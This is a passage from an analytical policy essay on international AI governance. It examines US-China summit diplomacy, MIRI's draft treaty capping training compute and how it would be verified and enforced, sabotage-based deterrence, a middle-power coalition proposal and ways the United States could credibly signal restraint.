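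He sounded more open after Shenzhen. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value." At a press conference on 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails" but also said that "whoever wins SI wins." These remarks are compatible if he means to accept rules that he negotiates with Xi and that cost American companies little. Such rules would not include a cap on training, which would cost those companies too much.

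China has not offered to slow down either. Its officials speak of both promoting and governing AI, and Xi's calls for human control don't include a limit on development. The bluntest accounts of Beijing's position come from Americans. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

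Both men have an interest in saying this, because it excuses the United States from pausing, but they may well be right. A pause that took effect now would leave the Americans ahead, and Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, has said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance." Cui Fan, a Beijing economist, thinks the Americans want to manage the risks jointly while keeping their advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The Soviet Union made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan.

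The American lead in AI may be one reason the United States and China are holding talks. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be any if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He seems to have meant that the lead lets the United States set the terms. The lead also gives China a reason to avoid binding terms until its position improves.

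Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. The Shenzhen meeting added one spoken understanding and no new text, which is consistent with his view. McGuire still thinks the talks are worth having, because they could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

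### Do weak promises lead to binding ones?

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. The Cold War offers some support for this view. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk a war. They signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty eight months later.

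By 1972 each side could be sure of striking back, which gave both a reason to accept limits, so the hotline did not necessarily cause the treaty. The earlier agreements probably made the negotiations easier, but they would not have persuaded a country that expected to win the arms race.

The treaty banning biological weapons shows how a weak promise can stay weak. The United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969, when it saw little military use for them, and three years later signed a treaty that banned them everywhere but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded its programme. Governments later spent about a decade negotiating a way to check compliance, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Ryan concludes that work on verification should begin early. The history also suggests that a ban without inspections can last for decades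 partly because it requires so little of its members, and that they may resist making it stricter.

The incident channel is more likely to lead to a treaty on AI training than the understanding on military decisions is. To use the channel properly, Washington would have to learn about accidents at American companies, agree with Beijing on which ones count as serious, and employ people who can assess a report. It would need similar abilities to carry out a treaty on training. The military understanding requires no such preparation, and either president can cite it as proof of progress without changing anything.

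Even a successful channel would not remove the main obstacle to a limit on training, which is that the United States would have to give up an advantage. Neither country has to give one up to use a channel, because it protects both from mistaken retaliation, which they want to avoid whoever is ahead.

Trump and Xi should have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A joint text that defined a reportable incident, or stated which military decisions require human involvement, would go further than anything they have published so far.

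## Two draft treaties against superintelligence and who could enforce them

No government has agreed to cap AI training, but campaigners have drafted two treaties that would require a cap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published the first in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would stop together and make everyone else stop too. Under the second, from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, smaller countries would begin without the United States or China. Both plans need to specify who would stop the United States if it changed its mind.

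### What the MIRI draft would forbid

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. A developer would need permission for any run above 10²² operations and could not go above 10²⁴. Anyone retraining a model from before the treaty would have to stay below 10²³. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had already passed 10²⁵ by 2025, the first being GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The ban would therefore cover some runs less than a tenth the size of GPT-4's. People could keep using existing models.

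The draft also controls hardware. Any cluster above 16 "H100-equivalents", a unit named after an Nvidia chip that was common in data centres in 2025, would have to sit in a registered building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 at the time. Somebody with an unregistered cluster of that size could secretly train a small model using 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴.

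These limits would weaken quickly if research continued. The draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall below one chip within three years to have the same effect. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Members could not fund, publish or teach it. Narrow work, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

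The United States would give up more than any other country. In the draft's own words, the treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead". The Washington Naval Treaty let the United States keep a larger fleet than Japan, but this treaty would set the same limit for every country. In return, the United States would get a verified halt in China, protection from accidents in other people's laboratories, and a veto over how the treaty works.

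### What inspectors could see

Other countries could easily find a very large cluster, but small clusters are much harder to find. The times and deadlines below come from the draft. The power figures assume that each chip draws 700 watts and exclude cooling.

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Could satellites find it? | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
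| 100,000 | 70 MW | 3 hours | Yes | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 28 hours | Probably | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 MW | 12 days | Sometimes | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kW | 4 months | No | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kW | 2 years | No | Year 2 |

The targets come from an appendix. The treaty text is stricter and gives governments 120 days to register everything, a deadline the appendix suggests they could not meet.

Clusters of around 1,000 chips pose the hardest enforcement problem, because they could be used to break the ban in under two weeks and the draft calls it "unclear" whether others could find them. Satellites would help only a little, so inspectors would depend on sales records, interviews and informants. The draft estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records already have large gaps. China would also have reason to doubt the records, because an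 American company, Nvidia, designs most AI chips and keeps many of the records itself.

Once a building is found, the draft calls for resident inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic to check what its chips are doing. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the work an operator had declared and compare the results. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could fit slower cables and leave the chips useful for little except running models. Locks built into the chips would be less intrusive, but the draft cites a 2024 estimate that making them secure against a government trying to cheat undetected would take two to five years, and it reports no significant progress since. The owner would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

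Two surveys from July 2025 broadly agree that some methods of verifying an AI agreement need further development. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, three that rely on hardware and three that rely on people, including whistleblowers. They warn that some of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat them. Harack, Trager and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think governments could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, although some would need further development first. A treaty signed in a crisis would therefore have to rely on people inside the buildings, the method that exposes most to a rival.

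These measures would not reliably catch a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers, and they might also miss dangerous uses of existing models. In August 2025, MIRI's team thought that running the models then available would not obviously do much to bring superintelligence closer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI coding agents now play a crucial role in building AI, which is arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. If they are right, inspectors would have to examine what models are working on as well as whether anyone is training them. MIRI's team says in its draft that it does not know how hard that would be.

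### A secret run in Nevada

The MIRI treaty gives authority to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The Council can act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body keeps the registers, inspects declared sites and updates the definitions, but either Council member can veto its decisions. The draft says this structure reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", and it probably does. However, a Council member suspected of violating the treaty could block action against itself.

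Suppose that three years after the treaty takes effect, Chinese analysts notice that an industrial building in Nevada gives off more heat than its registered business can explain. They suspect it contains 20,000 undeclared chips. That many chips would reach the limit in about 14 hours and a hundred times the limit in two months.

China first asks for an explanation under Article XI. The United States has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. A small breach could be over before the answer is due, but a training run a hundred times the limit would still be in its first week. The United States might reply that the building houses a classified weapons laboratory with no AI chips in it.

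The Technical Body can now compare chip sales with the registers, study electricity data and listen to whistleblowers. It must protect informants' identities, but another paragraph requires it to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments without filtering. The draft does not specify which rule takes precedence, so an engineer who reported the Nevada site could have her identity passed to the government she had accused.

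The Technical Body cannot send inspectors into the building on its own authority. China can request a challenge inspection, but under Article X the Council has to approve it by consensus, so the United States can refuse. MIRI's draft says these inspections are modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it reverses the convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. If Washington did agree, it would have 24 hours to open the building and could reject individual inspectors. Officials could search every vehicle leaving the site, so Washington could not easily move 20,000 chips in that time, but it could erase what was on the chips.

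China can also ask the Council to rule that the United States has broken the treaty. The Council could then demand hardware from the United States, call for sanctions or recommend that members use force. But the ruling also needs consensus, and the draft does not make the accused member abstain, so the United States can block it much as it could under the UN Charter.

Taking away the accused member's vote would not work on a council of two, because China could then convict the United States whenever it liked. A larger council might decide by a majority of the members not involved, but the United States would worry about being outvoted, as the Soviet Union did in 1946. It would be easier to remove the veto over inspections and keep it over punishment. Inspections could then expose a US violation, but other countries could not order the United States to disarm. China would find out whether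 its accusation was right, which matters a great deal because of what the next article allows.

### What China could do alone

Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" without the Council's permission if it has credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. Except in an emergency, the member should first try measures such as sanctions, freezing assets, refusing visas and appealing to the UN Security Council, where the United States has another veto. After that, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize chips or bomb the site.

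The article requires the action to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would make it stop. The attacker may not take territory or try to replace the government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

China would be the first to judge whether it had met them. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but it can condemn one only by consensus, so China could block a finding against its attack just as the United States had blocked a finding against the run. The treaty also makes the most serious allegation easy to make, because it assumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence, even if a company has merely trained a model the size of one from 2024.

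In a dispute between its two leading members, the treaty therefore leaves each to enforce it against the other, and they could make much the same threats without it. The treaty would still give China far more information about American chips than spying could, so China would be less likely to attack a harmless building. The United States would also have agreed in advance that secret training can justify an attack, which might make other countries more willing to join Chinese sanctions. But their governments would have to rely on what China chose to show them, because the treaty promises the full evidence only to the two powers.

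MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance, in which former enemies unite against an urgent common threat. The comparison suits a case where both powers confront a third country, but fits the Nevada case less well because one of the allies has become the threat.

### A year's notice

The United States could also leave openly. Article XV contains the same kind of exit clause as most arms control treaties, but it requires 12 months' notice, twice as long as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did. During that year, the country must send all its registered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment abroad, to a place the Council approves, or destroy them under supervision. No precedent for this condition was readily found in earlier treaties.

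A president who obeyed this rule would have no means of training a large model after leaving the treaty, and no computers to run the existing ones. A government withdrawing to build superintelligence would have no reason to comply, and would more likely give notice and keep its chips. In 12 months, one cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run about 3,000 times the limit.

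The notice of withdrawal would still give China a year's warning, and Article XII would continue to apply to the United States after it left. If the Council had only two members until then, China would be the only one left and could pass any finding it wanted, but the finding would carry about as much weight as a statement from the Chinese government.

The draft mentions stronger ways to prevent a breakout but leaves them out of the treaty. Each power could install switches in the other's clusters that would permanently disable them. New chips could need regular licences from several countries to keep working. Members could also move the most important data centres to third countries, which could seize them if a member left the treaty. Any of these measures would bind the United States more firmly than a promise to destroy its own chips, because other countries would already control the means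 of enforcement. But they would also let a hostile government, or a hacker who stole its codes, shut down computers that businesses depend on. The United States would have more to fear from this than China for as long as it has more chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that states can already restrain each other in this way without a treaty. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching a decisive strategic advantage would sabotage the rival's project, first with spies and covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, perhaps with missiles. They argue that because sabotage is fairly easy, each side should expect its own bid for dominance to fail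 and so should not make one.

Whether this would restrain the United States depends on China's calculations. Suppose China thinks there is a probability p that an American project will give the United States a decisive advantage, which would cost China D. An attack would stop the project with probability s, and American retaliation would cost China K. China gains by attacking if spD is greater than K, or

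p > K/(sD).

If D is 100, K is 20 and s is 0.5, China should attack once it thinks the project is more than 40% likely to succeed. If the United States spreads the work over enough sites to cut s to 0.25, the threshold rises to 80%, and China would probably wait too long. The threat of attack therefore gives the United States a reason to disperse and protect its data centres, which also makes them harder to inspect.

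A treaty like MIRI's would affect the same terms. Inspections would give China a better idea of p, and registering the large clusters would raise s because China would know where to aim. The promise not to retaliate is meant to lower K, but China would be relying on it when the United States had already broken a more important promise.

China also has to notice the project in time to sabotage it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the arguments on both sides. Those who think deterrence could work say that even a very fast improvement in AI would probably take long enough for China to detect it and respond, especially while American companies were still building up automated research. But China would find out too late if AI improved too fast, and if progress were too slow, the United States might never gain a decisive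 advantage, leaving China with nothing to deter.

The review also points out that watching a programme is easier than predicting what it will lead to. Chinese spies might report accurately on every American model without the leadership realising which one would change the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues argue that the same difficulty could lead to the opposite mistake. China might attack a project that was never going to succeed, because nobody can count AI as they count aircraft or missiles, and tests of its abilities are often wrong. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger, since a state usually knows when it has been attacked with nuclear weapons.

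The MIRI draft tries to solve this by setting the trigger in advance at a specific number of operations. This makes the rule clearer, but the threshold is very low. The United States would probably not believe a Chinese threat to bomb Nevada over a run slightly above 10²⁴ operations. If China instead waited for proof of real danger, it would again have to guess.

### Attacking a nuclear power

The draft cites several cases in which states used force to stop a weapons programme. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed inspections. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In every case, stronger states attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons. The draft also describes how North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation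 Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and continued its programme despite the UN sanctions that followed. These cases show that powerful countries sometimes enforce limits on weak ones, but they give little reason to expect that anyone could do the same to the United States.

An attack on an American data centre could also escalate. Many are near cities and share a power grid with homes and hospitals. According to the draft, an attacker could probably shut one down without much harm to people nearby. That may be true of a careful cyberattack, but American officials who discovered an intruder in the electricity network would not know whether the intruder meant to shut down only one building. If China fired a conventional missile, American radar operators could not tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

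Rendall and colleagues explain why such a crisis would be particularly dangerous in an AI race. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a country losing ground might hand the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine. Each side might secretly have damaged the other's systems, so both could go into a confrontation expecting to win. Some analysts also fear that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missiles, or build a defence that no missile could get through. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. But a government that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might still consider using it early.

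In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), an essay collection produced with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues instead that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. If she is right, the United States has less reason to accept a halt, and China has less reason to attack. But both governments would have to share her view, because one that expected to lose everything might still strike first.

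MIRI responds to these dangers by arguing that states may attack AI projects whether or not a treaty mentions it, and that writing down the conditions gives them other things to try first and makes abuse harder. This is reasonable for the early steps, since five days for an explanation are better than none. At the last step, though, the text would give legal cover to what would be the first direct attack by one great nuclear power on the territory of another, and Article XII is unlikely to determine how the attacked government responds.

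### Two governments over everyone else

The same rules that make the United States and China hard to restrain give them great power over other members. A French laboratory would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both present in the building, to train a model on 16 H100s for ten days. The Council could limit world chip production, and countries would need its consent to trade chip-making equipment. Its amendments to the treaty would bind every member as soon as the Council agreed to them, whereas the permanent members of the UN Security Council cannot amend the UN Charter by themselves.

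The Technical Body may permit runs above the limit for activities it considers safe, as long as neither Washington nor Beijing objects. Nothing obvious would stop the two powers from working together to keep everyone else below the limit while approving exceptions for themselves. The draft allows the Council to add members, but the existing members decide whom to admit.

The Technical Body would be less of a threat, because it would have no army and would depend on the two powers for its budget. Its director could tighten the limits for 30 days without approval, but would need the consent of both powers to go further. The United States could not remove the director without the Council's agreement, so the director would be somewhat safer than José Bustani was at the chemical weapons organisation. But the Technical Body could demand copies of partly trained models, and it would hold the location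 of every large cluster in the world. The draft openly says that gathering chips in fewer places makes them easier to disable. The Baruch Plan's survey of uranium raised the same worry in Moscow.

The research ban would require governments to monitor people as well as machines. The draft proposes interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in organisations that might return to forbidden topics. It estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, but around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may know the basics. Governments would have to decide how many of these people to monitor, and that number would grow if new methods made training cheaper. A government that already persecutes its critics would gain a respectable reason to question scientists about their work and their foreign contacts.

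MIRI accepts that its plan could help authoritarians but thinks the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This argument will persuade anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger, but it is weaker for someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, because the surveillance would begin immediately. Courts, legislatures and narrow legal definitions could limit the abuse in some countries. The draft suggests safeguards of this kind but does not include them in the treaty text.

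### A coalition without the superpowers

Middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no realistic chance of winning an AI race, have good reason to dislike both the race and a settlement run by its two leaders. Conjecture and ControlAI want them to form a coalition of their own. Its members would adopt inspection rules like MIRI's and use trade to make the superpowers join.

The proposal builds on *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier study by the same team. In that model, once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow, and other countries can do little except ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their independence afterwards. The claim that the lead can only grow is too strong. As Rendall and colleagues note, some analysts think spying could make any advantage short-lived. But a country could still want some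 protection against a lasting lead without being certain that one will occur.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and at least 20% of its people. The European Union and India together would just qualify, with roughly 21% of output and 23% of population. A group of rich democracies made up of the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily meet the economic condition but not the population one, since they have only about a tenth of the world's people. The threshold is meant to let countries show that they are willing to join without provoking a superpower before there are enough of them to matter.

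Members would then stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. Each time a country outside the agreement crossed one of a series of defined limits, all the members would together impose the next penalty, from tighter export controls through sanctions to complete economic isolation. This would spread the harm from any retaliation among them. As more countries joined, staying out would do a country more harm. Supporters hope that one superpower would eventually join to gain an advantage over the other, which would then have to follow.

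The coalition could put the most pressure on the United States by cutting off its chip supply. According to the MIRI draft, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of those chips. A coalition with the Netherlands and Taiwan could therefore do more damage to American AI than a much larger one without them. An embargo would take time to work, because the United States could keep using the chips it already had, which last a few years. Taiwan would also be unlikely to join, because it depends on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.

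MIRI thinks a ban could work without every country joining, provided its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. But it says that the fewer countries join, the more intrusive and destabilising their measures against the rest would have to be. A coalition that began without either superpower would at first need especially intrusive and destabilising measures.

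### Could Washington pick off the members?

The United States could work on coalition members one at a time instead of fighting the whole coalition. It could threaten one with tariffs, offer another a defence agreement and promise a third cheap access to its best models. For illustration, suppose ten countries join. Each values the coalition at 10, and a country that leaves loses another 2 in trade with each remaining member.

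The first country to leave would lose 10 + (9 × 2) = 28, so American tariffs that cost it 20 would not make it leave. But if Washington concentrated on that country and raised the cost to 30, the country would leave. The second would then lose only 26 by leaving, and the third 24. Once five members remained, each would lose 10 + (4 × 2) = 18, so the original tariffs would drive them all out. The coalition therefore has to prevent the first few departures, when members have the most to lose by leaving but Washington can put all its pressure on one country.

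A critic raised this objection in an online discussion of the plan, and one of the plan's writers agreed that the first version had not dealt with it. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. In the example, raising the loss from 2 to 4 per remaining member would mean the first country to leave lost 46. Five members could then leave before the next one faced a loss smaller than the 28 that the first faced under the original terms. But the remaining countries would have to impose these penalties on a former partner while the United States was threatening them too. When the United States wanted Bustani out of the chemical weapons organisation, most members voted with it or abstained, even though they had much less at stake than their trade.

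The writer put more weight on conviction. Leaders who joined for superficial reasons would be easy to bribe, he wrote, but a government would be hard to tempt if it expected the United States to dismantle its state even after a good outcome of the race. In the example, such a government might value the coalition at 100 instead of 10. That conviction could hold a coalition together, but only once many governments held a view of AI that hardly any has expressed so far.

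Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the proposal for honestly stating what it would take but considers it impossible to sell. He objects that it offers no way out once a country has committed, while the rewards for defecting are great. He also sees no way an American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and thinks trying to dictate it would turn Americans against AI safety in general. He would rather middle powers focus on defending themselves against misuse and protecting their economies.

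His argument about incentives is strong, but he concedes that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage. He calls using it "economically suicidal", but says a country might do so anyway if the next few years went badly enough. The coalition's supporters have a similar situation in mind. They and he disagree mostly about whether governments would become frightened enough to use that leverage while trade could still influence the outcome.

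### Claiming a right of self-defence

If sanctions failed, coalition members would claim a right to self-defense. The proposal would treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which could justify force under the UN Charter. In 1946, the American delegation made a similar suggestion about preparations for atomic war.

The legal claim would be much weaker here than under MIRI's treaty, where the United States would have signed a text that allowed Protective Actions against it. A coalition of middle powers cannot take away an outsider's rights just because its members agree that the outsider has attacked them. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force count as an armed attack. Training a model involves no force. The coalition could argue that superintelligence is a danger the Charter's authors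 never imagined, but the United States could veto any Security Council resolution endorsing that argument.

The military claim is weaker still. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but none of them could credibly threaten nuclear war over an American training run, and no middle power could bomb Nevada without expecting retaliation. Cyberattacks are more plausible. The proposal expresses hope that economic measures would at least slow the superpowers and give the other countries time to prepare a more serious military deterrent, which it describes as having a good chance of working. The United States would see those preparations and could use them to argue that it needed superintelligence sooner.

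Conjecture and ControlAI accept that their plan depends on timing. Early on, diplomacy and trade might be enough, because the United States would have to weigh a real economic loss against an uncertain gain. Once its leaders believed that superintelligence was within reach, they might tolerate complete isolation for a few years in the hope of winning permanently. The coalition could therefore put the most pressure on the United States early, when few people could prove the danger was real and coalition members would find the cost hardest to justify.

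## How the United States could limit itself before it gains a decisive lead

If other countries cannot stop the United States from building superintelligence, they may still want it to limit what it could do to them afterwards. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the American government could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling". With such limits, the United States could keep developing AI, so it would give up much less than under a halt.

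The United States would limit itself for its own benefit, mainly to avoid a preventive attack, which could do it extreme harm even if it won the resulting war. Ikenberry's leading state instead accepts limits to win willing cooperation. Patell and Guest point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

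The US government would have to make the promise, even though private companies build the AI. The government can buy what the companies make, and rivals may assume they have close ties to it even when they have few. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

### Why a promise made now may not last

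Suppose the United States has promised not to attack a rival. If attacking today would gain it 20 units but lose it 40 in trade and reputation, it would keep its word. Now suppose superintelligence raises the gain to 100 and cuts the loss to 10, because other countries can do little to punish it. The promise would no longer restrain it. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. It doesn't arise in the repeated game, where conditions are assumed to stay the same.

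The other difficulty, called the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions may change. Nixon signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and George W. Bush, who wanted missile defences more than Nixon did, withdrew from it. Even the same president might become more aggressive once domination looked easy. No official has ever held that much power, so a record of moderate behaviour would be weak evidence of how one would use it, and rivals might assume the worst.

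In principle, a large enough penalty would solve both problems, because it would deter even an aggressive successor. But it is hard to find a penalty that would still hurt a country that had outgrown every other country.

### Why an aggressive government would send the same signals

A government can try to prove its intentions with a costly signal, an action it would be less willing to take if it did not mean what it said. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

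| Signal | When the government pays | Does restraint lower the cost? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | Yes, to nothing | A public pledge that it would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Paying for research on making AI obey rules |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | No | Continuing to fund that research every year |
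| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers some or all of the money | Leaving valuable assets with another country |

Sunk costs fail to show rivals that the United States is restrained, because an aggressive government would be willing to pay even more than a restrained one. Suppose an aggressive American government would gain 100 by subjugating its rivals, a restrained one would gain nothing, and a preventive war would cost either government 30. The rivals will attack unless the United States makes a large, unrecoverable payment. A restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 130, since it would avoid the war and keep its chance of gaining 100. The rivals would therefore learn nothing from any payment the restrained government was willing to make. Instalment costs have the same weakness, and a dominant state might also stop paying them.

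Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking the pledge is at least 100. A government would then make the pledge whether or not it was aggressive. Its rivals still couldn't tell which kind it was, but they wouldn't need to, because neither kind would gain by breaking the pledge. With a smaller penalty, an aggressive government would make the pledge, wait until it was strong enough and then attack. A government would refuse to make the pledge only if it feared its rivals catching up so much that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. Its refusal would show its rivals that it was aggressive.

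It is hard to see where a penalty of 100 would come from. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, particularly if they thought they had gained from the breach. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but this would matter less to a state that no longer needed those governments. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei which suggests that fear of losing a good reputation can make assurances more credible, but they doubt reputation would be enough on its own.

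A reducible cost works even if an attack angers no one, because the government has already handed over something valuable and loses it by attacking. What it hands over must still be worth at least 100 to deter an aggressive government.

### When partial reassurance is enough

These tests are demanding partly because they assume a rival is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest note that a real government might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it against anyone.

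Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States subjugated it and 30 if it fought a preventive war. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the chance of subjugation, so it attacks only if it puts that chance above 0.3. It estimates the chance by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to its three beliefs, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Rival | Advantage is possible | America gets it | America would use it | Chance of subjugation | Does it attack? |
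|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | about 0.41 | Yes |
| Alarmed but partly reassured | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 | about 0.28 | No |
| Less certain | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | No |

The United States could prevent a war with the alarmed rival by persuading it that its chance of being subjugated was 35% instead of 50%, which would still leave the rival far from trusting the United States. The less certain rival would not attack even if it were sure that the United States would use its advantage, because its chance of being subjugated would then be exactly 30%.

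The example also shows why changing intentions matter. Suppose the alarmed rival sees only a 0.2 chance that the current president would use the advantage, but a 0.25 chance that a restrained government would turn aggressive before gaining it. The third belief becomes 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.4. The chance of subjugation is then about 0.32, and the rival attacks.

A war might also fail to stop the American project. If a war had a 50% chance of success, the rival would attack only if it put the chance of subjugation above 60%. A rival that expected to catch up within ten years would need reassurance only for those ten years.

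### Would nuclear weapons still protect America's rivals?

The first belief in the table may be the weakest. James Fearon argues in his chapter of the Perry World House collection that AI is unlikely to free any country from the risk of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly secure against invasion by China or the United States. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let the United States conquer a nuclear-armed state.

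To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against any that survived. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden bombs at about the same time. If, hypothetically, there were 200 targets and the United States had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it would have about an 87% chance of missing at least one. At 99.9%, the chance of a miss would still be 18%. Nobody could rehearse the whole attack, so the president would not know which figure was right.

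Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely, because missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. A country could smuggle bombs into American cities or send them into ports on underwater drones. Ukraine has smuggled ordinary drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields with them. Fearon doubts that AI could guarantee protection against such methods unless it could control people's minds. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, also thinks there is a lot of hype in claims that military AI will transform deterrence.

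Fearon makes a strong case against the conquest of a nuclear power, but other dangers remain. He accepts that a country with better AI might seize territory its opponent cared less about. He also expects AI to help small groups make biological weapons and spread distrust. Countries without nuclear weapons would have to rely on another country's for protection.

Fearon's argument also has to persuade the leaders who would order a preventive attack, because, as Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection, stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. If they accepted Fearon's view and put the first belief at 0.2, they would have no reason to attack in the example, however hostile they thought the United States was. The United States would also give up less by promising restraint, since it could not have safely trampled its nuclear rivals.

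### What Congress and the president could do now

Some measures need no new technology. American diplomats could repeat the same assurances for years, which would prove little but might help rivals notice if American aims were changing. Presidents could appoint military leaders with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. Congress could limit the secretary of defence's power to withhold details of the most secret weapons programmes from all but a few of its members and staff.

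A more ambitious reform would make it harder for a president to start a war alone. Presidents have ordered attacks without congressional approval, including air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress before a significant armed conflict, which it defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting, or expected to last, more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that an attack with AI weapons might involve no soldiers and finish much sooner.

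Rivals could read a new law, but they could not see whether secret programmes complied with it. A later Congress could repeal the law, and a president might ignore it, as the Trump administration ignored the notice period for leaving the Open Skies Treaty. A reform aimed specifically at AI weapons could even alarm rivals, because it would suggest that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

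### Leaving assets where others can seize them

The United States could make its promise not to attack more believable by giving another country something valuable to hold. In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the deposit and keeps or destroys it if the United States attacks.

A government that got its deposit back on a fixed date could attack the next day. Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips to avoid this. The United States could keep many of its chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so it would never need to bring them home.

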